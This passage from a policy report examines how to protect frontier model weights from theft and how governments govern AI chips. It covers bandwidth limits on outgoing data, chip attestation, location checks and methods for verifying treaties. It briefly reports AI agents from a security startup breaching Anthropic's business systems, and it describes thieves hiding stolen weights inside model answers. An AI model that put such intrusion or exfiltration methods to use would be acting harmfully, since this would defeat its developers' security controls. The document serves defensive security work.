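| Attacks specific to AI | Training a copycat model on the original's answers | Better only if few outsiders can use the model |
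| Unusual access to data or networks | Picking up signals that leak from equipment | Little |
| Physical access | A break-in at the data centre | Depends on the country |
| Supply chain | A doctored update or chip | Better for the layers it covers, which rarely include the chips |
| Human intelligence | A bribe, or a spy who applies for a job | Better if the state helps to vet staff |

RAND gives the weakest and strongest defenders opposite advice on software flaws. At SL1, the lowest security level, it recommends existing security products because an organisation that writes its own is more likely to add flaws than to fix them. At SL5, the highest, all software must come from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source. A small laboratory that replaced well-tested products with home-made ones would therefore probably make its weights easier to steal, especially as fewer defenders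 look for flaws in a national product.

Storing weights requires very little software, however. RAND wants the code that touches the weights to be simple and to rely on as little outside code as possible. It doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict review, because they depend on so many other components. The flaw that spread among vLLM and several other serving programs through copied code is an example of this problem. A state that wants to write its own code could protect its weights better with a small program that only takes in questions and returns answers than with a national operating system.

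An attacker with a stolen password can get into a national system as easily as a foreign one. RAND recommends defenses such as physical security keys for logging in and a second person's approval for sensitive actions, which work with products from any country.

### Suppliers and the October intrusion at Anthropic

Even a national stack usually runs on foreign chips. Thiergart and colleagues point out that someone who can alter a chip during manufacture can install a back door that bypasses every other defence. The United States has a Trusted Foundry programme for sensitive chips, but even American companies can use it only under a government contract.

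A mixture of suppliers may work better than a purely national set. For encrypted links between sites, the SL5 draft requires two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, a principle it takes from the NSA. If one device were domestic and the other foreign, neither a foreign government that controlled one vendor nor a hacker who had found a flaw in only one device could read the traffic. This protection costs far less than replacing either supplier.

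Attackers can also get in through ordinary office software. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral reported that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). These included the company's sales, personnel and IT systems (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said that the agents had not reached its weights, source code or users' conversations, and accused Cathedral of overstating the risk.

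A national laboratory also needs software for payroll and e-mail, and a local vendor's version might be no harder to break into. Where that software comes from matters less than whether an intruder can get from the office network to the weights. The incident doesn't show how hard that would have been at Anthropic. Cathedral's agents got in within a day, and a hostile state could use the same foothold for months.

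### Can a state vet people better than a company?

Also in October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recorder in a conference room. Officials say the aim was to record sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights, and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. But an insider can steal secrets without taking the weights. RAND notes that a model's architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

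CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) reports that the engineer is a Saudi national. A citizens-only hiring rule would have excluded the engineer, but it would also have excluded many talented researchers, a loss that would hurt a small country most, and it would not stop a foreign intelligence service from bribing or threatening a citizen.

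Background checks would help more, and a state-backed laboratory has an advantage in doing them. Thiergart and colleagues propose five grades of clearance for staff, but think laboratories may need the government's help to vet people well enough for SL5. A private company can use only information that the law lets it see. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider working under a foreign state's influence, from the threats that its ASL-3 security standard must withstand (Anthropic 2026).

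A laboratory can get this help without using any national software. It may also have to accept its own government as a risk. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services conduct hacking or physical operations domestically. An investor or minister who can pressure the security team is also an insider, and RAND recommends vetting investors for that reason.

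### A limit on outgoing data

Model weights are harder to steal because the files are large. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if a data centre physically can't send out more than 10 gigabytes, an attacker can't steal more than 10 gigabytes over the network. A slow cable can enforce such a limit even if every computer behind it has been hacked.

Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and the only connection out carries one megabit per second. Copying the file takes

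8,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 8,000,000 seconds

which is about 93 days, even if the thief uses the whole connection and nobody notices.

That figure is too optimistic, because a thief doesn't need the exact file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how far thieves could shrink weights before sending them out. RAND points out that a model often still works well when each weight is rounded to four bits, and suggests that a quarter of some models' weights might be enough to give a thief dangerous capabilities. It therefore advises defenders to assume that a thief needs to send at most a tenth of the file's size. At one megabit per second, that would take only about nine days.

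RAND proposes that at SL4, no more than about 5% of the weights' size should leave in a year. For a one-terabyte file, this means 50 gigabytes, or about 13,000 bits per second. At that rate, the whole file would take 20 years to steal, and a version a tenth of the size would take two.

The limit also applies to the answers sent to users. At about 48 bits per English word, 13,000 bits per second carries about 270 words per second, or roughly 25,000 answers of 300 words in an eight-hour working day. That would probably be enough for a ministry, but a chatbot with millions of users would need more. National sites therefore have an advantage, because a model that serves only one country's officials can have a much tighter limit than a global service.

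Text compresses better than weights, so compressing a model's answers would allow a stricter limit on outgoing data. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* goes further and suggests keeping the strongest model behind a very tight limit, where it answers short questions from a weaker model that writes the full text outside. Thieves can also hide stolen data inside normal-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking that the answers are what the model would have produced, which could slow a secret theft from minutes or hours to days or years.

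RAND's specialists disagreed strongly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful defence that would barely affect normal use, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. For a global service, the sceptics have a good case. For a national site with few users, the limits seem the most worthwhile of the SL4 measures, though they would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk.

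A country can install a low-bandwidth connection without having its own software, but it needs control of the building. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't meet the SL4 rules on storing weights, which apply to every connection between the protected machines and the outside world. A domestic data centre could meet them, as could a foreign provider willing to build a separate site.

### Who vouches for the chip?

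Like any other data, encrypted weights are exposed once a machine decrypts them to use them. Confidential computing keeps them at that moment inside a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's administrator can't read. The owner of the weights gets signed proof, called attestation, of what the machine is running. In outline, it works like this:

1. The chip maker puts a secret key into each chip and signs a certificate saying that the key belongs to a genuine chip.
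2. When the machine starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with its secret key.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signature, the maker's certificate and the fingerprint.
4. If all three are right, the owner sends the key that decrypts the weights, and the chip uses it only inside the sealed area.

Confidential computing protects the weights from a dishonest cloud operator and from most hackers who break into the machine. It also lets a developer place a secret model in a foreign data centre without simply trusting the people who run it. RAND's specialists overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step, but in 2024 they did not consider it ready for everyday use on AI chips. Strubel still had the same doubt in 2026.

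The proof is only as trustworthy as the chip maker's certificate. A government with legal power over the maker could order it to certify a key that belongs to no real chip. Anyone holding that key could pose as a secure machine and receive the decryption key from the owner of the weights. An attacker who stole the maker's signing key could do the same. No such case is publicly known for AI chips, but a national laboratory that runs its own operating system on Nvidia hardware still has to trust an American company at step 3. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the protection also relies on similar features in the computer's main processor, as Thiergart and colleagues note, so the owner may have to trust a second company.

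A country with its own chips could issue its own certificates. Thiergart and colleagues consider Ascend-CC, a research design built around the AI chips of the Chinese company Huawei, promising because it doesn't rely on the main processor. A country without a chip industry could partly make up for this by requiring both the maker's certificate and a record that the state's own staff made when they received and tested each chip. A forged certificate for a chip they never handled would then fail the check.

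Chip makers' security promises for commercial confidential computing exclude attackers who can open the machine, according to the SL5 draft. Such a person might be able to read data as it travels between components or tamper with the chip itself. It therefore matters who owns the building, because a developer that sends its weights to a foreign government's data centre can rely on the technology to keep out remote hackers but not the government. RAND and *AI Security Priorities* both recommend tamperproof modules that hold the weights and never release them, though RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

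### Many sites or few?

Governments that want AI they can't lose may seek to keep frontier weights on their own soil, either by training secret models or by persuading a foreign developer to install a copy. The main argument for this is availability. When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, users abroad had no copy to fall back on. If ten countries held copies, a single government would find it harder to cut off everyone's access, and no single fire or missile could destroy every copy.

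A thief needs only one copy of the weights. If each of ten sites has an independent 2% chance of losing them in a year, the chance that at least one does is 18%, and it rises to 25% if one careless site has a 10% chance. Good practice at the other nine sites can't make up for the weakest one. Because every site holds the same weights, a capable state will look for the least secure site.

More sites also weaken the limit on outgoing data. Suppose ten sites hold the same one-terabyte model and each may send out 50 gigabytes a year. A thief with access to all ten could take a different part from each and collect a version a tenth of the size in about ten weeks, instead of the two years it would take from one site. The ten countries could prevent this by sharing one yearly allowance, but each would then have only a tenth as much capacity for answers. They would also have to share scarce security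 specialists, since ten sites at SL4 would need about 1,000 in total.

Separate national models avoid part of this problem. Stealing one reveals nothing about the others, and each may be less capable than the best American model, so a theft could do less to help a rival catch up with the leader. Separate models offer less protection against criminals who want a model that can find zero-days or help build weapons, because any sufficiently capable model would do, and each new national model gives them another target.

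Ukraine and Estonia protected their state records by copying them abroad, since losing a land register would be worse than a stranger reading it. With dangerous model weights, however, theft would be worse than loss. RAND's list of attack routes includes armed break-ins and military takeover, so a country that fears invasion would need a way to erase its copy of the weights within minutes, and probably shouldn't host one at all.

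For routine work, most countries can rely on an open-weight model. The case for hosting a local copy of a secret frontier model is strongest for the few countries that can run an SL4 site and have tasks, such as defending their power grid, that a weaker model can't handle. The developer and the host government could share control, with the developer holding the decryption key and the host controlling the building and its network connection. The host could not easily copy the model, and a foreign hacker would have to get past both the developer's and the host's protections. But a foreign government could still order the developer to withhold the key the next time the machines restarted, so the host would need to agree with the developer in advance on how long the model may keep running without the developer's approval.

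## What do separate national stacks mean for governing computing power?

Governments that want to limit who develops powerful AI have concentrated on hardware, because chips cannot be copied the way a file of model weights can. This approach, called compute governance, steers AI development by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. Most of its tools work because American companies have to obey American law, so a country that makes its own chips to avoid depending on another country also escapes much of this control.

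Only a few companies, including Nvidia, design the best AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips are easy to count because each has a serial number, and advanced ones hold a secret key that can prove their identity. Large training runs are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. An Nvidia B200 draws about a kilowatt, so 100,000 of them need 100 megawatts before cooling, enough for a small city.

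Monitoring computing power works only for the largest AI systems. Korea's Motif spent about $15 million on computing, too little to attract attention. Developers are also getting better at spreading training over several sites, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists among the difficulties of checking what others are building.

### Licences, inspections and cloud records

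An export control requires the seller to get a licence before sending a chip to certain countries or buyers. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022, and in June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's models. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the US government still allows Nvidia's H200 into China case by case. The H200 is one generation behind Blackwell chips such as the B200.

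Export controls still apply to a chip after its first sale, but officials often lose track of it. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), many chips pass from Nvidia through server builders and a few big distributors to a scattered network of resellers. Nvidia is liable for a diverted chip only if it knew what the reseller intended. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* adds that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has too few resources to do much about smuggling.

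Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The men allegedly used dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already sent to China, and one allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing its chips were being smuggled into China.

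A government can also attach conditions to a sale. Foreign data centres on an American list of approved users must keep inventory logs and report to BIS twice a year. Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require foreign companies that rent out its chips to run Fleet Intelligence, software that can track processors for US government audits.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a test that doesn't require inspectors to travel. BIS would pick chips at random from a register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. If a company had secretly moved a tenth of its chips to China, a request for 30 chips would include at least one of the moved chips about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9³⁰). For the test to work, embassy staff would have to recognise a chip with a swapped serial number.

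A company that can't buy chips can rent them, and American export rules have not generally covered remote use. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those that train large models. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors examine how much computing capacity cloud firms provide to their customers. Training Upstage's Solar Open 2 took about two million chip-hours, an amount that should stand out in such records unless a customer splits the work among several providers.

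### Timing a chip's reply

In 2024 nobody could tell where a chip was, or who owned it, after it had left the exporting country, according to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024). The leading proposal for changing this measures how long a chip takes to answer a message:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number over the internet.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
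3. The server checks the signature, which proves which chip replied, and notes how long the reply took.
4. The server works out how far away the chip could be.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the message spent at most half of that time travelling each way, so the greatest possible distance in kilometres is

d = 200 × t / 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 km of the server, and probably much closer, because cables bend and the chip needs time to sign. If the server is in Singapore, this rules out mainland China, which is roughly 2,000 km away. If the server is in Hanoi, the reply would have to arrive within 1.4 milliseconds to rule out China, because the border is only about 140 km away. A check near a border therefore needs a server very close to the data centre.

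An owner can delay a chip's reply, but that makes the chip seem farther away and may prompt an inspection. Making it seem closer is harder because no signal travels faster than light. Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use fast private cables, but this should work only if the checker drew a smaller circle by assuming slower, ordinary internet routes. Radio signals cover nearly 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious checker would widen the 1,000 km circle to 1,500 km. Someone who extracted a chip's key or took over the trusted server could still fake a result. The method also can't find chips in a warehouse or on a ship, because they are not connected.

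Location checks on chips would cost little. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Developers have already built a rudimentary version for Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* notes that cloud customers could also use location checks to confirm that a provider processes their data where the law requires. A ministry could test its sovereign cloud this way.

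### Will Congress require it?

Reuters (2025) reported in May that eight lawmakers from both parties had introduced the Chip Security Act in the House, which would require chip makers to build location verification into chips before exporting them. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Hoefer (2025) had also argued in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the plan was not yet viable and could do more harm than good.

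Nvidia's engineers seem to disagree with their own trade association about whether chips can be tracked. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him they could do it, though never in writing. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), this goes further than anything the company has said publicly. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, objects that the trade associations want proof at global scale before any rule takes effect, and that nobody can provide this proof without deploying the technology.

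The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026. By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported adding the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill, having not backed them before (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. The final text was not yet out on 4 December, so location checks were likely but not yet law.

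Even if the Chip Security Act passes, it may not make signal timing compulsory, because the Commerce Department could choose facility inspections or company statements instead. Of the two other bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and target Chinese companies' remote use of chips abroad, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. The administration is less keen on new limits. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need for more restrictions on older Nvidia chips.

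### Alleged back doors in the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to keep selling to China under American export limits. Washington stopped those sales in April 2025 and relented in July. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the chip, and cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. David Reber, its chief security officer, wrote a few days later that built-in back doors and kill switches would be a gift to hackers.

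The regulator published no technical evidence, and Beijing had a commercial reason to cast doubt on a rival to Huawei's chips. But the regulator's suspicion of American plans had some basis. Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) likewise describes a chip that could work out its location and restrict itself in a forbidden area. To a customer abroad, this means that a foreign government can switch off the chip.

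According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the Chip Security Act prohibits features that weaken cybersecurity or disable a chip without due process, and postpones more invasive measures until after a feasibility study. The Commerce Department must also ensure that the required mechanism adds no exploitable flaws. But due process under American law may not reassure a foreign government, especially after an order that gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

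A location check by itself reveals very little. A chip that sends a 100-byte reply every hour sends less than a megabyte a year, while RAND would let 50 gigabytes a year leave an SL4 site that holds a one-terabyte model. The greater risks come from how the check is installed and from keeping a central register of chips. Nvidia would install the check through an update channel that the US government can already order it to misuse. The register would show where each customer's AI hardware is, which would interest spies and, in a war, anyone choosing missile targets.

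A remote shutdown would be more dangerous than a location check, because anyone who stole the signing key might be able to stop every data centre in a country. A buyer could reasonably accept a location check if outsiders can read its code and confirm that it only signs replies, but should refuse a shutdown feature. Location checks would not work on the isolated networks that RAND recommends for SL5, because machines there could not reply to a server on the internet. Inspectors would have to visit the sites with the most dangerous weights instead.

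### What does a country with its own chips escape?

Huawei has built most of an AI stack for China. It designs the Ascend chips, the CANN software for programming them and MindSpore, a framework that competes with PyTorch. It also runs a cloud and makes operating systems. If Chinese developers use all of this, American tools for governing computing power lose most of their effect.

| Tool | With imported American chips | With a full domestic stack |
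|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Washington can refuse a licence | Washington can restrict only the foreign machines and parts that chip factories still need |
| Conditions of sale | The buyer accepts logs, inspections or tracking software | The country accepts only the conditions it chooses |
| Cloud reporting | American providers can report large foreign customers | Domestic providers report to their own government, if at all |
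| Location checks | The maker holds a record of each chip's key | The domestic maker has the record, and foreign governments have no way to check a signature |

Location checks would still work on a Huawei chip, but Huawei and the Chinese government would control them. China could use them to enforce its own export rules. This would also matter to other countries, because Huawei is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). A customer there could buy AI hardware without American conditions, but China would become its supplier state.

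China's stack is not yet complete or equal to America's. The Ascend 960, due for sale in 2027, still trails Nvidia's best chips. Huawei tries to make up for this by linking very large numbers of processors into one computer and by making its own memory. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei has brought forward the training version by nine months but admits that supply can't keep up with demand. The shortage suggests controls on chipmaking machines still have some effect.

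### Do export controls slow rivals or speed them up?

Supporters of export controls argue that a rival with fewer good chips will train fewer powerful models. Opponents argue that a ban gives the rival's own chip makers a protected market, so they improve faster and the United States loses influence. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that America "is best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". Nvidia earns money from that policy, but that does not make the argument wrong.

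Both claims can be true over different periods. Suppose a country could import 10 units of computing power a year, but a ban forces it to rely on its own factories, which produce 2 units in the first year and double their output every year. The country would get less than 10 units a year for the first three years and 16 in the fourth, and by the end of the fifth it would have 62 units in total instead of 50. If output grew by only 30% a year, annual output would not reach 10 units until the eighth year. These numbers are invented, and real imports would grow too, but the example shows that the result depends mainly on how fast domestic factories can expand. Limits on chipmaking machines may therefore matter more than a ban on finished chips.

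The evidence from China fits parts of both arguments. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports that Eric Xu, a Huawei leader, claims Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. Huawei concedes that reliable figures on Nvidia's share are hard to get. The claim is plausible, since Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, though it still sells less advanced chips there. But two governments are keeping Nvidia out, so higher sales would not prove that Huawei has caught up technically.

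The controls are only one reason for China's effort. In 2015 China set goals for making more of its own chips, and in 2025 officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington had allowed its sale. Ending the controls would probably slow Huawei's growth somewhat without persuading Beijing to depend on Nvidia again. Beijing condemns the proposed American laws as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

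### Could rivals verify an agreement?

If the United States can no longer control China's computing power, it might seek an agreement on it instead. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) describes Senate Democrats pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi Jinping as the two leaders met in September 2026. Washington then announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. After another meeting in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. A guardrail such as a limit on the size of training runs would do little if neither side could check the other's compliance.

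*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building a device called a flexHEG into AI chips, to check that their owners keep agreed rules without revealing secret details of the work. It would replace a neutral inspector, which the major powers are unlikely to agree on. In one version, described in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), states that can make AI chips would add flexHEGs to a large share of their data-centre chips. The devices would only report violations, and the other states would respond by other means, probably including an end to their own compliance. Another version would enforce the rules directly, which comes closer to a kill switch.

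With separate stacks, China would make the flexHEGs in Huawei's chips and the United States those in Nvidia's. Each side would have to confirm that the other's devices report accurately, and Britain's inspection of Huawei's telecoms equipment suggests this would be hard. Joint designs would help, and inspectors could take apart randomly chosen finished chips. Even then, a skilfully altered chip may look normal.

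Monitoring the network from outside requires less trust in the chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes tamper-evident taps, devices that copy some of the traffic between AI servers. A check could work like this:

1. The developer declares what code each group of chips is running.
2. The taps record random samples of the data that go in and out.
3. Inspectors work out what those data should look like if the declaration is true.
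4. They compare the result with the samples.

If an undeclared training run produced 1% of the traffic, 500 random samples would include some of it more than 99% of the time. The inspectors would also have to recognise that traffic and make sure that no data left the chips by another route. Tapping individual chips would be much harder, because chips exchange data with their memory many times faster than servers do with one another.

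Step 3 may depend on a compiler that both sides trust, so each country would want to check the other's compiler for hidden code of the kind Thompson described. The two countries could also install two taps in a row, one from each country, as the SL5 draft suggests for encryption devices. The records would have to stay in a jointly guarded room, because otherwise each side would worry that the taps were collecting its model weights.

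Taps can't find a data centre that nobody has declared. Export records give the United States a rough idea of how many American chips China has, but it has no such records for Huawei's. Suppose a factory processes 10,000 silicon wafers a month, each with room for 60 large chips, and half of the chips work. It makes 300,000 working chips a month, so an inspector whose estimate is 5% too low would miss 15,000 a month. If those 15,000 were as fast as the chips Upstage used to train Solar Open 2, they could repeat the training in less than six days.

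Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret weapons programme partly because it concentrated on facilities Iraq had declared. The agency later began judging each country on a broader range of information. For AI, this information might include electricity use, satellite images, purchases of chipmaking machines and the output of chip factories. A country that makes every part itself leaves fewer traces in other countries' trade records, though it still needs a lot of electricity.

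*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that countries could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, provided the monitored states cooperated to some extent. But most of the methods need years of research first, including data centres that both sides trust and ways to track the whole chip supply chain. Avellar and Grunewald hope that export checks will provide practice for international agreements. The checks might provide practice with timing servers, cameras and inspections, but inspectors would learn little from them about Huawei's chips. To learn about those, they would need China to let foreigners examine hardware that it developed partly to keep foreign governments out, and the United States would have to open its own data centres in return.
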